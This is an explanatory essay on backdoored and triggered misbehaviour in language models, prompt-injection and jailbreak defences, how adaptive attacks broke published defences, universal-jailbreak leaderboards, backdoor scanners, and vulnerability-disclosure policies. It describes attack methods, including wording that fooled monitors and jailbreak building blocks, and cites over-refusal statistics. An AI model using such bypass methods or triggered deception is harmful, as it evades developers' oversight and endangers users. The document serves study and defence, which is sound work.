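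In another experiment, Betley and colleagues made this kind of broad misbehaviour depend on a trigger. They trained GPT-4.1 on 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 questions and answers that matched Hitler's biography, such as one naming Wagner as a favourite composer. The 90 questions all asked for answers in the same unusual format. The model normally identified itself as ChatGPT, but in that format it took on Hitler's persona and became broadly misaligned. When Dubiński and colleagues tested models trained this way, the models gave their name as Hitler 31% of the time in the special format and gave misaligned answers to 11% of a set of general questions. A reviewer who checked the training data one example at a time would have had little reason to object to an answer like the one about Wagner.

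Dubiński and colleagues then showed that a model can acquire such a condition from mixed data, without anyone choosing a trigger phrase. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which contained a poisonous ingredient, and every poisonous recipe was for fish. The model never gave a misaligned answer when asked what to do about boredom on a road trip. It did so 8.7% of the time when asked about boredom on a fishing trip, although this training data contained only recipes. In a second experiment, they mixed insecure code with examples of good conversation. Misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% in the standard test, even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture. The rate was 22.3% with only 20% insecure code when a system prompt asked for answers formatted like Python code.

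Later training on good examples greatly reduces misalignment. After 10,000 of them, a model first trained only on insecure code gave misaligned answers to 0.41% of questions with the coding prompt. That rate is low, but it is about ten times the rate without the prompt. The standard test, which omits the prompt, would have shown almost no misalignment.

The researchers chose the harmful data themselves, so these experiments do not show how often such conditions arise by accident. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes a possible case outside the laboratory. CrowdStrike, a security company, tested the open model DeepSeek-R1 on 50 programming tasks, each with many variations in the system prompt. When the prompt mentioned no client or place, 19% of the code had vulnerabilities. When it said the code was for an industrial control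 system based in Tibet, 27.2% did. References to Uyghurs and Falun Gong also made the code significantly less secure.

The rates come from another language model's judgements of the code, which matched a human annotator's on 91% of a sample. CrowdStrike does not know the cause, but thinks DeepSeek is unlikely to have trained the model to write insecure code. It suspects a form of emergent misalignment, in which training for political conformity led the model to associate certain names with bad qualities. From outside, such an accident would look much like a crude backdoor.

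### What inspection cannot rule out

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a developer who has a model's weights cannot, in general, find a backdoor by examining them. They imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The classifier is accurate, but the company can tell a customer how to change a few digits of the requested amount so that the bank approves the loan.

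Formally, the classifier h̃ gives each application x an output of −1 or 1. The company also keeps a secret key, bk, and a procedure that uses it to turn x into a very similar application x′:

x′ = Activate(x; bk), with h̃(x′) = −h̃(x).

The backdoor is undetectable if no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish h̃ from an honestly trained classifier noticeably better than guessing.

Goldwasser and colleagues first assume that the bank can only submit applications and see the decisions. Their method adds a check for a digital signature, a code that anyone can verify but only the holder of a secret key can produce. If part of the application is a valid signature for the rest, the classifier reverses its decision. The bank could submit applications for years without finding a valid signature. The method works for any classifier if one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse,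 exist. Most of modern cryptography relies on the same assumption.

Their other result holds even if the bank can read every weight and all the training data, but only for certain simple networks. The main example has the form

h(x) = sgn( Σ_i w_i cos(2π(⟨g_i, x⟩ + b_i)) ).

An honest company draws the numbers g_i and b_i at random and trains only the weights w_i, while a dishonest one draws g_i and b_i from a distribution that looks random but contains a hidden pattern. Adding the secret key to an application flips the sign of every cosine, which reverses the decision. Finding the pattern would require efficiently solving certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), and cryptographers believe these problems are hard.

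The attacker in both results is the trainer. Somebody who posts documents on the web cannot choose a network's random numbers, and Goldwasser and colleagues think that backdoors planted by data poisoning would probably not be undetectable in their sense. The results concern classifiers, not language models. In the networks of the second result, the g_i and b_i stay as they were drawn. Developers normally adjust all of a network's weights, and it is an open question whether this backdoor could survive that. The theorems show that a buyer who distrusts the trainer cannot rely on any inspection method to clear every model, but they don't show that anyone has hidden such a backdoor in a chatbot.

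### An attack on the supply chain

On the security reading, a backdoor means that somebody without authority altered the data or the weights, and every product built on the model inherited the damage. This account applies whether the result is gibberish, a stolen file or a loan decision, because it needs no theory of the model's motives. A loss of integrity may also lead to a loss of confidentiality. Wang and Luan note that poisoning can make a model more vulnerable to attacks that reveal whether a particular record was in its training data.

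A developer who takes this view looks for the point of entry. They try to find out which documents contained the phrase, who could have written them, which other models were trained on the same collection, and who had access to the weights between training and release. It also makes sense to look for anything an attacker would need, such as an outside address to receive the files.

### An aim without an attacker

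The alignment reading starts from the deployed model, which has a conditional disposition that its developer did not intend. Alignment researchers worry that ordinary training could also produce such a disposition. They use the term "deceptive alignment" for a model that works out what its training rewards and behaves accordingly until it detects signs that training is over. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a post by the alignment theory research organisation ARC, treats such a model as a special kind of backdoored model, in which the trigger is the signs that training has ended and the training process plays the role of the attacker.

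ARC also explains where the analogy fails. In the game it studied, an attacker makes a backdoored copy of a model that differs from the original on only a small fraction of inputs, and the trigger is chosen at random. If the fraction is small enough, a defender with unlimited computing power can usually recognise the trigger when it arrives. The defender trains several new models on the suspect model's answers and checks whether the suspect model disagrees with the majority, which works because the new models have probably never seen the trigger. But a deceptively aligned model would choose when to misbehave by reasoning about its situation, and training new models from scratch could produce the same deception again. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), the paper behind the post, calls defences based on learning unsatisfying for this reason.

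A developer who takes the alignment view would therefore compare how the model behaves when it appears to be under test with how it behaves when it appears to be deployed. The results of Dubiński and colleagues suggest that the developer should also test the model on prompts that resemble unusual parts of its training data. Looking for someone who planted the behavior would not reveal either problem, because there may be no such person.

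### Origin or present disposition?

Suppose two companies have email assistants with identical weights. A stranger planted a trigger phrase in the first assistant. The second picked up the same phrase from training documents that nobody had tampered with, where it appeared by chance beside file transfers. Both assistants leak the same files when they read the phrase. If "misaligned" describes the model itself, it must apply to both assistants or to neither. "Compromised" describes what happened to a model, so it applies only to the first.

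Judging a model by its present disposition has a practical advantage, because the origin of that disposition is often unknown. A company that uses DeepSeek-R1 to write software for a Tibetan client needs to know that the code may be worse, even if nobody has established why. The reason probably doesn't affect whether the model is fit for the job.

But defining a backdoor by disposition alone would make the word cover too much, since almost any network has adversarial examples. Goldwasser and colleagues distinguish the two because anyone might find a natural weakness, whereas their backdoors require a secret key and can exist in a model that would otherwise be robust. The origin also affects the risk, even when the weights are the same. The stranger who planted the phrase knows it and can send it when the mailbox contains something valuable, but an accidental trigger has no effect until somebody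 happens to write it.

A dishonest trainer also makes the alignment label harder to apply. The company that sold the bank its classifier got the behaviour it intended, so if alignment means matching the developer's intentions, the classifier is aligned, even though the bank is the victim. It is misaligned only relative to what the bank ordered. The security label is easier to apply, because the bank authorised the company to train the classifier but not to keep control of it.

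Both labels can be correct for the email assistant, though "planted motive" may claim too much. The company could block the phrase in incoming mail and trace the poisoned documents without learning how far the change in the model goes. To find out, it could put the phrase in front of questions unrelated to files. If the assistant answers them normally, the attacker planted a narrow habit or a false belief. If it starts to lie and give dangerous advice, as the models trained on insecure code did, "motive" becomes a more reasonable word.

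## Which defences work, training the model or securing the system?

A company that finds a trigger phrase in its email assistant can ask the developer to retrain the model, or it can block the phrase in incoming mail. Alignment researchers mostly try to change what a model tends to do, while security engineers usually assume that the model will sometimes do the wrong thing and try to limit the damage. In published tests, defences of both kinds range from nearly perfect to nearly useless, and much of the difference comes from how hard the testers tried to break them.

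### What a success rate of 1% means

The easiest way to test a defence is to collect prompts that have worked before and count how many still do. Suppose one attempt in a hundred succeeds. That sounds safe enough, but an attacker can try more than once. If each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, chance of succeeding at least once. After 300 attempts, the chance is about 95%. To keep it to 1% over 100 attempts, a defence would need to reduce the attacker's success rate to about 0.01% per attempt.

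Real attempts are rarely independent. An average success rate of 1% might mean that every forbidden request works once in a hundred tries, or that one request in a hundred always works and the others never do. Repeating a request for malware helps a lot in the first case, but not at all in the second if malware is among the requests that never work. An attacker can also learn from each refusal, in which case the formula underestimates their chance of success.

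Adaptive attackers use what they know about a defence, including what they learn from its refusals. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) compared adaptive and fixed attacks on Anthropic's models, using 7,826 harmful requests. Fixed tricks such as ciphers and role-play templates worked in 0.17% of about 47,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.8 and in 0.04% on Claude Fable 5. An attacking model that read the replies and searched through a tree of rewordings succeeded on 8.5% of the requests to Opus 4.8 and 5.0% of those to Fable 5. A developer who had tested only the fixed tricks would have missed almost all of these weaknesses. Most of the adaptive successes came within one or two rewrites, so persistence helped less than the formula suggests.

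The newer Fable 5.1 did worse than Fable 5. Tree search succeeded on 8.8% of requests, and a single persuasive rewording, without feedback, succeeded on 7.6%, compared with 0.4% for Fable 5. Franco used a different attacking model against Fable 5.1, which may explain part of the change.

The measured rate also depends on how success is judged. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automated judges with human labels. On 330 answers with no outright refusals, the best judge counted 3.9% of the failed attacks as successes. Another widely used judge, from JailbreakBench, was right about only 64.7% of the answers it called successes. Franco required four of five judge models from different companies to agree, and in one campaign against Opus 4.8 this panel confirmed only 15.5% of the successes flagged by the attack's own scorer. A difference of a few percentage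 points between the rates in two papers may therefore mean little.

### Twelve defences and an attacker who adapts

The differences in *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) are much too large for the choice of judge to explain. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere adapted their attacks to each of twelve published defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero. The automated attacks all worked in roughly the same way. A program proposed prompts, scored the defended system's responses, and used the scores to write better prompts. In one version, reinforcement learning trained a language model to write the attacks. In another, a language model repeatedly altered the most successful prompts. The researchers also ran a contest in which more than 500 people attacked the defences by hand.

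| Defence | How it works | Adaptive attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text and tells the model to attend to it | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
| RPO | Adds a protective prompt found by optimisation | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against known jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to ignore instructions in data | 100% |
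| MetaSecAlign | Gives agents similar training | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Use a separate classifier to look for attacks | Over 90% each |
| PIGuard | Uses a similar classifier | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input stops a model from repeating a secret word | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

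The fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a standard test for agents, had success rates as low as 1% against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% against MetaSecAlign.

Successful attacks often exploited how the defence worked. Prompt Sandwiching reminds the model of what the employee wants, so the attackers presented their task as a step that the assistant had to complete first. MELON runs the model a second time, asking it only to summarise what the tools returned, and detects an injection if the model still follows a command. The search found wording that told any system doing a summary to ignore the command, which made the second run look clean. Attacks on the specially trained models often imitated a system prompt, which fits the finding of Ye and colleagues that models identify who is speaking largely by style. Many of the texts that got past the classifiers read like dull office policy,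 and a classifier strict enough to catch them would also block much genuine mail.

The human contestants did better than automated search. On a subset of the tests, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the contestants collectively beat every defence they faced.

Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could be broken, and deliberately did not measure how much effort that would take. They gave the attacker plenty of computing power and, against the classifiers, the confidence score after each attempt. A stranger who sends one email to a company gets no such feedback. The defences also faced different benchmarks, so the table is not a ranking. The researchers still recommend classifiers as one layer, because these stop unsophisticated attackers. But their results undermine most of what was originally claimed for the defences, and show that a low attack success rate on old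 prompts is almost no evidence of how a defence will handle new ones.

### What training can do

Refusal training works well on plain requests, and its main drawback is that models also refuse people who mean no harm. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) reports results for both dangerous and harmless biology requests. On a test set of severely dangerous requests, GPT-5.4 gave safe answers 96.1% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the new models, 94.3%. On harmless requests about advanced biology, GPT-5.4 refused 30.4% of the time and Sol only 1.1%. OpenAI accepted slightly more unsafe answers from the model in return for far fewer refusals of harmless requests. Its other safeguards around the model probably made this easier to accept.

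It makes sense to publish a model's score for harmful content alongside its score for refusing harmless requests, because a developer can always improve one by worsening the other. A model that refused everything, for example, would get a perfect score for harmful content but be useless. Scale AI's FORTRESS leaderboard reports both scores for each model.

Instruction-hierarchy training, which teaches a model to rank instructions by their source, is the main training defence against prompt injection. OpenAI tests it with known attacks hidden in tool results. On "connectors", which link a model to services such as a mailbox, GPT-5.1 scored 0.649 and Sol 1.000. On a stronger set of attacks aimed at web search and function calls, they scored 0.423 and 0.910. If the score is the share of attacks that the model resists, Sol still obeys 9% of the stronger attacks, and an agent with that failure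 rate would obey at least one of ten independent attacks about 61% of the time.

The progress since GPT-5.1 is real, but both sets contain only known attacks, so a perfect score has the same weakness as the low attack success rates that Nasr and colleagues overturned. In August OpenAI added a test with GPT-Red, a model trained by self-play to keep finding new attacks, which is closer to facing an attacker who adapts.

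Adversarial training applies the same idea during training. Nasr and colleagues point out that, in earlier work on image classifiers, training against a fixed set of attacks failed as soon as the attacks changed. Only training that kept searching for new attacks gave meaningful robustness, and only to the kinds of attack it searched for. The language-model results described earlier fit this pattern. Park and Kim's training worked well against their own kind of attack, whereas adversarial training did not reliably remove the *Sleeper Agents* backdoors.

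### Filters and probes around the model

Probes that detect harmfulness from a model's activations began as a research tool for understanding models, and OpenAI now uses them as a safeguard. In GPT-5.6 Sol, classifiers monitor the activations while the model writes. If the activations suggest that a harmful answer is coming, the system pauses the text being sent to the user while a separate check either blocks the answer or lets it continue. Another pair of safeguards screens every conversation. A fast classifier flags those about biology or cybersecurity, and a slower reasoning model then compares the flagged answers with OpenAI's policy.

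The card reports an experiment that tested the model with and without the safeguards around it. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, then ran the best one on a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the model completed 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. So the model's own training did little to stop this attack, and the attack hardly reduced the model's skill. With blocking on, the jailbroken model's rate fell to 10.0%, and after further fixes to zero. The fall to 10.0% is better evidence for the safeguards, because the zero shows only that OpenAI fixed a weakness it already knew about.

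On a deliberately difficult test set, the monitoring system caught 94.8% of the high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of the cybersecurity ones, so it missed about one in five of the latter. OpenAI argues that an occasional miss matters less than it seems, because a serious cyberattack takes a model dozens or hundreds of turns. If each turn gets past the safeguards with probability q, and one block ends the attempt, the chance of completing m turns is

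q^m.

Even with q = 0.9, an attacker would finish 50 turns only about 0.5% of the time. The argument weakens if the attacker can retry a blocked turn, and it fails for a universal jailbreak that keeps q close to 1 on every turn. OpenAI therefore worries more about universal jailbreaks than about tricks that work once.

OpenAI says that Sol's safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful cyber activity than those of earlier models, and accepts that they also create friction for people with innocent purposes. A blocked user can retry the prompt on a less capable model. Security researchers and biologists who need fewer restrictions can apply for "trusted access", which OpenAI grants after checking who they are. An access programme can use evidence from outside the conversation, whereas a model trained to refuse has to rely on what users type about themselves.

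### FAR.AI's leaderboard

Developers usually measure a model's safeguards against those of its predecessor, which makes it hard to compare companies. According to *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them. In July 2026 the non-profit FAR.AI published a leaderboard that runs the same attacks on every company's model.

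To build the attacks in *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) broke known jailbreaks down into 67 parts. These included 23 ways to embed a request, such as leaving a gap in an invented manual for the model to fill, along with personas, encodings and scripted follow-up questions. The parts can be combined in more than 100 million ways. A program assembled 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced attacker assembled another 500.

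Each model was then tested against the 1,500 attacks in three rounds. To pass the first, an attack had to work on at least half of eight harmful requests in one of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Attacks that passed were tried on 24 more requests, and those that passed again were tried on all 72 in the domain. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the 72.

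| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random attacks | Universal, of 500 expert attacks | Total | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

For Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal in at least one domain. The expert had not tailored them to any model.

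The counts for Grok and Gemini are probably too low. When Timm and colleagues compared their automated judge with human judgements, it had counted 2.3% of failed attempts as jailbreaks and missed 23.6% of real ones. With that miss rate, an attack that worked every time would score about 76%, barely above the threshold. The judge also did not check whether the dangerous answers were accurate, so the leaderboard measures how often safeguards fail more than how much help an attacker would get.

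All the models ran through their companies' own services, with whatever filters those companies use, so the leaderboard compares whole systems. It doesn't show how much of Fable 5's success came from training and how much from classifiers. Timm and colleagues credit more than a year of work on layered defences at Anthropic and OpenAI. The chemistry and explosives results support this explanation, because all the models recognised almost every request as harmful and refused it when no jailbreak was present. Grok and Gemini could recognise and refuse these requests, but their refusals did not hold when the prompt changed.

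Defences also seem to improve where a company puts its effort, as Davies's team found with biology. Ten of the expert's attacks were universal in biology on Grok 4.3, and none were on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 did about as badly as Grok 4.3, or worse.

### How the UK institute still found universal jailbreaks

The UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.6's safeguards in several rounds and, according to OpenAI, found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round, often within hours. Some of the jailbreaks kept working through long agent tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, and seemed to leave the model's abilities intact. FAR.AI ran 1,500 attacks on the same model within days of its release and found none.

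The two results are compatible because the attacks were so different. Timm and colleagues fixed their attacks in advance and excluded any method that changes an attack in response to the target, partly because such searches cost too much to run across so many attacks and requests. The institute's testers could adapt their attacks, and they had more information than a criminal would. OpenAI showed them its policy wording, the written reasoning of its safety monitor and the classifiers' results in real time, so they could see which safeguard had stopped an attempt and change the part that triggered it.

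The system had also changed. OpenAI says that by the launch on 9 July it had worked to reproduce and fix the jailbreaks the institute reported. FAR.AI tested Sol in the week of 13 July, so some of the institute's attacks might no longer have worked by then, although the institute expects further testing to find similar ones.

There could also be many universal jailbreaks among the random combinations even though a sample of 1,000 contained none. If a share p of all the combinations were universal jailbreaks, the chance of finding none in the sample would be (1 − p)^1000. This is about 5% when p is 0.3%, so the result is consistent with any share up to roughly 0.3%, or 300,000 of the 100 million combinations. FAR.AI's own announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), accordingly calls the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health".

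The same thing had happened with the previous model, GPT-5.5. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak, but The Decoder reports that the institute developed one in six hours that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. Franco's tree search also got harmful answers from Fable 5, for 5.0% of requests, but these were separate successes across ten broad categories of harm, so they don't amount to a universal jailbreak.

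The leaderboard still measures a difference between models. Someone with ordinary skills who copies tricks from public forums will probably get much further with Grok 4.5 than with Sol, although expert teams with inside information can break both.

### Keeping the stranger's email away from the tools

With a jailbreak, the harm is usually in the text, so a safeguard has to recognise harmful text. When the assistant forwards invoices to a stranger, the harm comes from an action, which ordinary software can block without understanding the email that prompted it.

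The oldest way to do this is least privilege, which means giving the assistant only the permissions that the current task needs. An assistant summarising mail needs to read it but not send it, so no wording in the stranger's email can make the mail tool deliver the invoices. The company also has to find every other way data can leave. In EchoLeak, a browser sent stolen data while loading an image. Removing the permission to send mail also stops the assistant from replying to any.

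User confirmation leaves the permission in place but requires the employee's approval before it is used. OpenAI trains its models to request confirmation before high-risk actions, under a policy in the system message that companies building on the model can adjust. This is convenient, but it relies on the model to recognise that an action falls under the policy, and a model that has mistaken the stranger for the employee may not request confirmation. If the mail software requires confirmation before any message leaves the company, the model cannot skip that step even if it makes this mistake. Both methods depend on someone reading the requests, and an employee who has approved forty harmless messages today will probably approve the next one without looking.

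Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues proposed a more thorough separation in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Their system, CaMeL, builds on Willison's earlier suggestion to divide the work between two language models. Suppose the employee asks the assistant to send a customer the invoice the customer requested this morning.

1. The planning model sees the employee's request and a list of tools, but no mail. It writes a short program that finds the customer's email, extracts the invoice number and the reply address, fetches the invoice and sends it.
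2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line.
3. When the program needs something from the email, the interpreter gives the email to a reading model that has no tools. This model can only fill in the blanks, here a number and an address.
4. The interpreter labels every value with where it came from and who may see it. Anything computed from the email inherits the email's label.
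5. Before the mail tool runs, the interpreter checks the labels against the company's policy. If invoices may go only to the customers named on them, an unknown address fails the check, and the interpreter stops or asks the employee.

If the morning's mail also contains the hidden instruction to forward all recent invoices, the instruction never reaches the planning model, and the reading model cannot send anything. A hostile email could still make the reading model return the wrong invoice number or address, so the values need labels.

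CaMeL comes closer than the other defences to the parameterised query that Willison had hoped for, because the program is complete before any untrusted text arrives. It also doesn't need either model to recognise an attack. Nasr and colleagues did not include CaMeL among the twelve defences they attacked, and their methods would be less effective against it, because the model that reads an email has no mail tool, even if an attacker rewords the email thousands of times. An attacker would have to find a bug in the interpreter or a gap in the policy, and software engineers already know how to look for those kinds of mistake.

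In the designers' own test on AgentDojo, an agent using CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, against 84% with no defence. That seems a fairly small loss, but the test may not include the tasks that CaMeL hinders most. If the employee says "deal with whatever this email asks for", for example, the planning model cannot write the program without reading the email. Somebody must also write the policies, and overly strict ones will bring back the constant requests for confirmation. And CaMeL cannot stop an injection that needs no tool, such as the job applicant's hidden line in a CV.

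CaMeL also does not stop the employee who wants malware, because the employee is the user whose instructions it protects. The separation works against prompt injection because the attacker and the user are different people.

### Checking a model for backdoors

Least privilege and CaMeL's policy check also limit a backdoored assistant, because they apply to its actions regardless of what caused them. If the policy forbids sending files to unknown addresses, the trigger phrase cannot make the mail tool send them there. These defences give no protection when the planted behaviour is something the assistant is allowed to do, such as writing code with a subtle flaw. To prevent that, the company has to find the backdoor.

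Data provenance means recording where each training document came from and who could have changed it. With these records, a developer can leave out sources that anyone can edit, and can find the other affected models once somebody discovers poisoned text. Checking a random sample of documents can't replace these records. If all the training documents for Souly and colleagues' largest model were about the same length, a reviewer who read 10,000 at random would have roughly a 1.6% chance of seeing any of the 250 poisoned ones. A reviewer who did see one might not recognise it, since some of the training examples that Dubiński and colleagues describe looked harmless individually.

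A company that downloads an open model can also compute a hash, a short fingerprint of the file, and compare it with the one the model's developer published. A match shows that nobody altered the file on the way, but the developer's own copy could still contain a backdoor.

Model scanning looks for a backdoor in the weights of a trained model. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), by Microsoft researchers, describes a scanner for open models. Backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned training examples, and often reproduce pieces of them when given only the markers that normally begin a conversation. The scanner collects these pieces, picks out phrases that might be triggers and tests each one. A real trigger tends to hold the model's attention almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, and to make the model's predictions of what comes next more or less certain. The scanner recovered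 working triggers from several kinds of backdoored model without advance information about what to look for. Scanning takes computing time, but it doesn't change the weights, so the model remains as useful as before.

A scanner of this kind needs the model's weights, so a company that rents a model over the internet can't run it. It also looks for a trigger phrase, and a model that misbehaves whenever the conversation turns to fishing may not have one. Goldwasser and colleagues' theorems rule out a scanner that could clear every possible model, but a scanner can still catch the backdoors that people actually plant.

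Probes can detect the behaviour instead of the trigger. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), researchers at Anthropic recorded the activations of the *Sleeper Agents* models on a general question, such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, followed by "yes" in one copy and "no" in the other. The difference between the two gave them a direction in the activations. A case where the model was about to misbehave scored higher along this direction than a normal one more than 99% of the time. The probe needed no example of the trigger, and it worked on models where safety training had failed. The researchers warned that deliberately planted backdoors may be unusually easy to detect this way, so the result might not carry over to a model that became deceptive on its own.

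### What the impossibility proofs leave open

Two theoretical arguments suggest that no defence can be complete. Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* reports a proof by Apostol Vassilev, who also worked on NIST's taxonomy of attacks. The proof builds on Gödel's 1931 theorems, which show that any consistent theory with a finite set of axioms, if it is rich enough to include arithmetic, cannot prove some true statements. Adding one of these statements as an axiom leaves others that still cannot be proved. Vassilev argues that, similarly, for every finite set of guardrails some prompt makes the model disregard them, and that adding a rule against that prompt leaves room for another.

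Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues argued in *LLM Censorship: A Machine Learning Challenge or a Computer Security Problem?* (2023) that no filter can reliably judge a model's output by its meaning. For example, whether a program is malware depends on what it does when it runs, and no algorithm can determine that correctly for every program. They also point out that a user can ask a capable model to encode its answer, so that the filter sees only scrambled text, and that an attacker can split a forbidden task into individually harmless questions and combine the answers.

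A defender can avoid the first two difficulties by blocking anything the filter cannot interpret, though this makes the system less useful because it also blocks some harmless code and encoded text. The divided task is harder to stop. If every question is one that honest people also ask, the filter has nothing to detect, as with the phishing emails that look like ordinary work. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that developers should treat the problem as one of computer security and control who has access to what. OpenAI does part of this through its trusted access programmes and by looking for suspicious patterns across all of an account's conversations.

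Neither argument shows how hard it is to find a working attack. A combination lock is useful even though some combination opens it, because trying them all takes too long. Vassilev accepts this. His proof gives attackers no method, and he recommends aiming for a point where "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources". Developers would do this by constantly searching for new attacks, fixing the weaknesses they find and limiting the damage from attacks they miss.

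The defender can also make each failed attempt expensive. Suppose a try succeeds with probability s, and each failure has a probability d of getting the account banned. The chance that the attacker succeeds before being banned is

s / (s + (1 − s)d).

With s = 1% and d = 5%, the attacker has about a 17% chance of succeeding before being banned. Without bans, the same attacker would have a 63% chance of succeeding within 100 tries and would almost certainly succeed eventually. Attackers can open new accounts, so bans don't make success impossible, but they make it more work. Training a model to refuse lowers s and monitoring raises d, so both reduce the attacker's chance of success.

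Defences so far seem to have made attacks more expensive without stopping them. The UK government, summarising two years of the AI Security Institute's tests, says that safeguards are improving but that every system tested can still be bypassed in some way. Whether the cost is high enough depends on the attacker. A bored teenager may give up long before spending $14,000, while a criminal gang that expects to steal millions would consider it cheap. A jailbreak that one person finds can also help many others until the developer fixes it. And if several models can answer the same dangerous question, an attacker can choose the one that is cheapest to jailbreak. In July 2026 that price was $58 for Grok 4.5, or $24 for someone interested only in cyberattacks, however well Anthropic and OpenAI had defended their models.

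## Which team handles a report, and when may the finder publish?

A developer can't fix a jailbreak it doesn't know about, and the finder is often an outsider. An employee who discovers how to get the email assistant to write malware must work out where to report it and how much they may say publicly afterwards. Both depend largely on whether the developer treats the finding as a security vulnerability, a safety risk or objectionable content.

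### How Google sorts reports

Many software companies run a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws. In October 2023 Google published a table of the AI flaws it would accept, and the table also appears in its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*. A prompt injection qualifies if it is invisible to the victim and changes the victim's account or assets. A jailbreak that produces forbidden or misleading text in the finder's own session does not qualify, and Google directs such reports to the feedback tools in its products. If the email assistant were Google's, an injected email that altered the employee's account would qualify, but the malware would not.

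Google first accepted these injections as "abuse risks" rather than security vulnerabilities. A vulnerability is a loophole that needs closing, but an abuse risk often comes with a feature that people want, so Google keeps the feature and tries to limit its exploitation. In October 2025 it opened a separate programme for AI, in which one panel decides rewards for both abuse and security reports using one table, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. The top reward of $20,000 is for an attack that changes a victim's account or data in a flagship product such as the Gemini app. SecurityWeek also lists prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues as out of scope. Google describes the excluded cases as problems with content, so an injection that steals a victim's data presumably still qualifies because of the theft.

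Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, write that Google excludes jailbreaks because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". A security engineer can usually pass a bug to whoever maintains the code and close the report once the code is fixed. Changing what a model will write may involve the people who train it, those who maintain its classifiers, and specialists in the subject of the harmful requests. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, found two further reasons in Google's policies: a jailbreak affects only the user's own session, and preventing jailbreaks completely may be infeasible.

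The argument about sessions works for a factual error that only the finder sees, but malware harms people outside the session. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute that the work must take so long, because some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. The UK AI Security Institute's tests of GPT-5.6 give each side some support, since OpenAI could work on particular jailbreaks before launch but could not rule out similar ones. A developer may need years to make refusals reliable in general, but it can use a good report to update a classifier much sooner. Google's reason therefore explains fairly well why it doesn't pay for each jailbreak as a separate bug, but it is a weaker reason for giving the finder nowhere to describe one.

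Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's feedback tools. A user can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, but gets no acknowledgement and can't track the report. A separate form for illegal content warns that Google may take no action. Both tools are for reporting a particular answer, but someone with a universal jailbreak needs to explain a method.

### What other developers accept

Piao and colleagues examined the policies of 264 companies that build AI products. They found that 36% had no public channel for reporting vulnerabilities and that only 18% mentioned AI flaws. When a policy named a kind of flaw, whether the company accepted reports of it depended mostly on how closely it resembled an ordinary breach. All nine policies that mentioned unauthorised access to data accepted reports of it. Ten of the 14 that mentioned prompt injection accepted such reports, but only three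 of the 11 that mentioned jailbreaks did. The companies' reasons for excluding AI flaws included a lack of demonstrable impact, results that nobody could reproduce, and the view that the model was behaving as expected. Because the counts are small and the study ends in August 2025, the findings are better evidence of the general pattern than of the exact rates.

OpenAI's public security bounty covers vulnerabilities in its systems. In March 2026 the company added a public bounty for safety risks that may not meet the definition of a security vulnerability, including prompt injections that hijack a victim's agent (OpenAI, 2026). A reported injection must work at least half the time. This spares OpenAI's staff from investigating flukes, but it excludes some attacks that would work in practice. If an injected email works one time in ten and the attempts are independent, an attacker who sends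 ten emails has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9^10).

The safety bounty excludes jailbreaks, which OpenAI handles through occasional private campaigns. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) describes a 2025 campaign on biological risks for its ChatGPT agent. Another campaign, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), ran from April to June 2026 and offered vetted applicants a $25,000 prize for finding a single prompt that would get answers to five secret questions.

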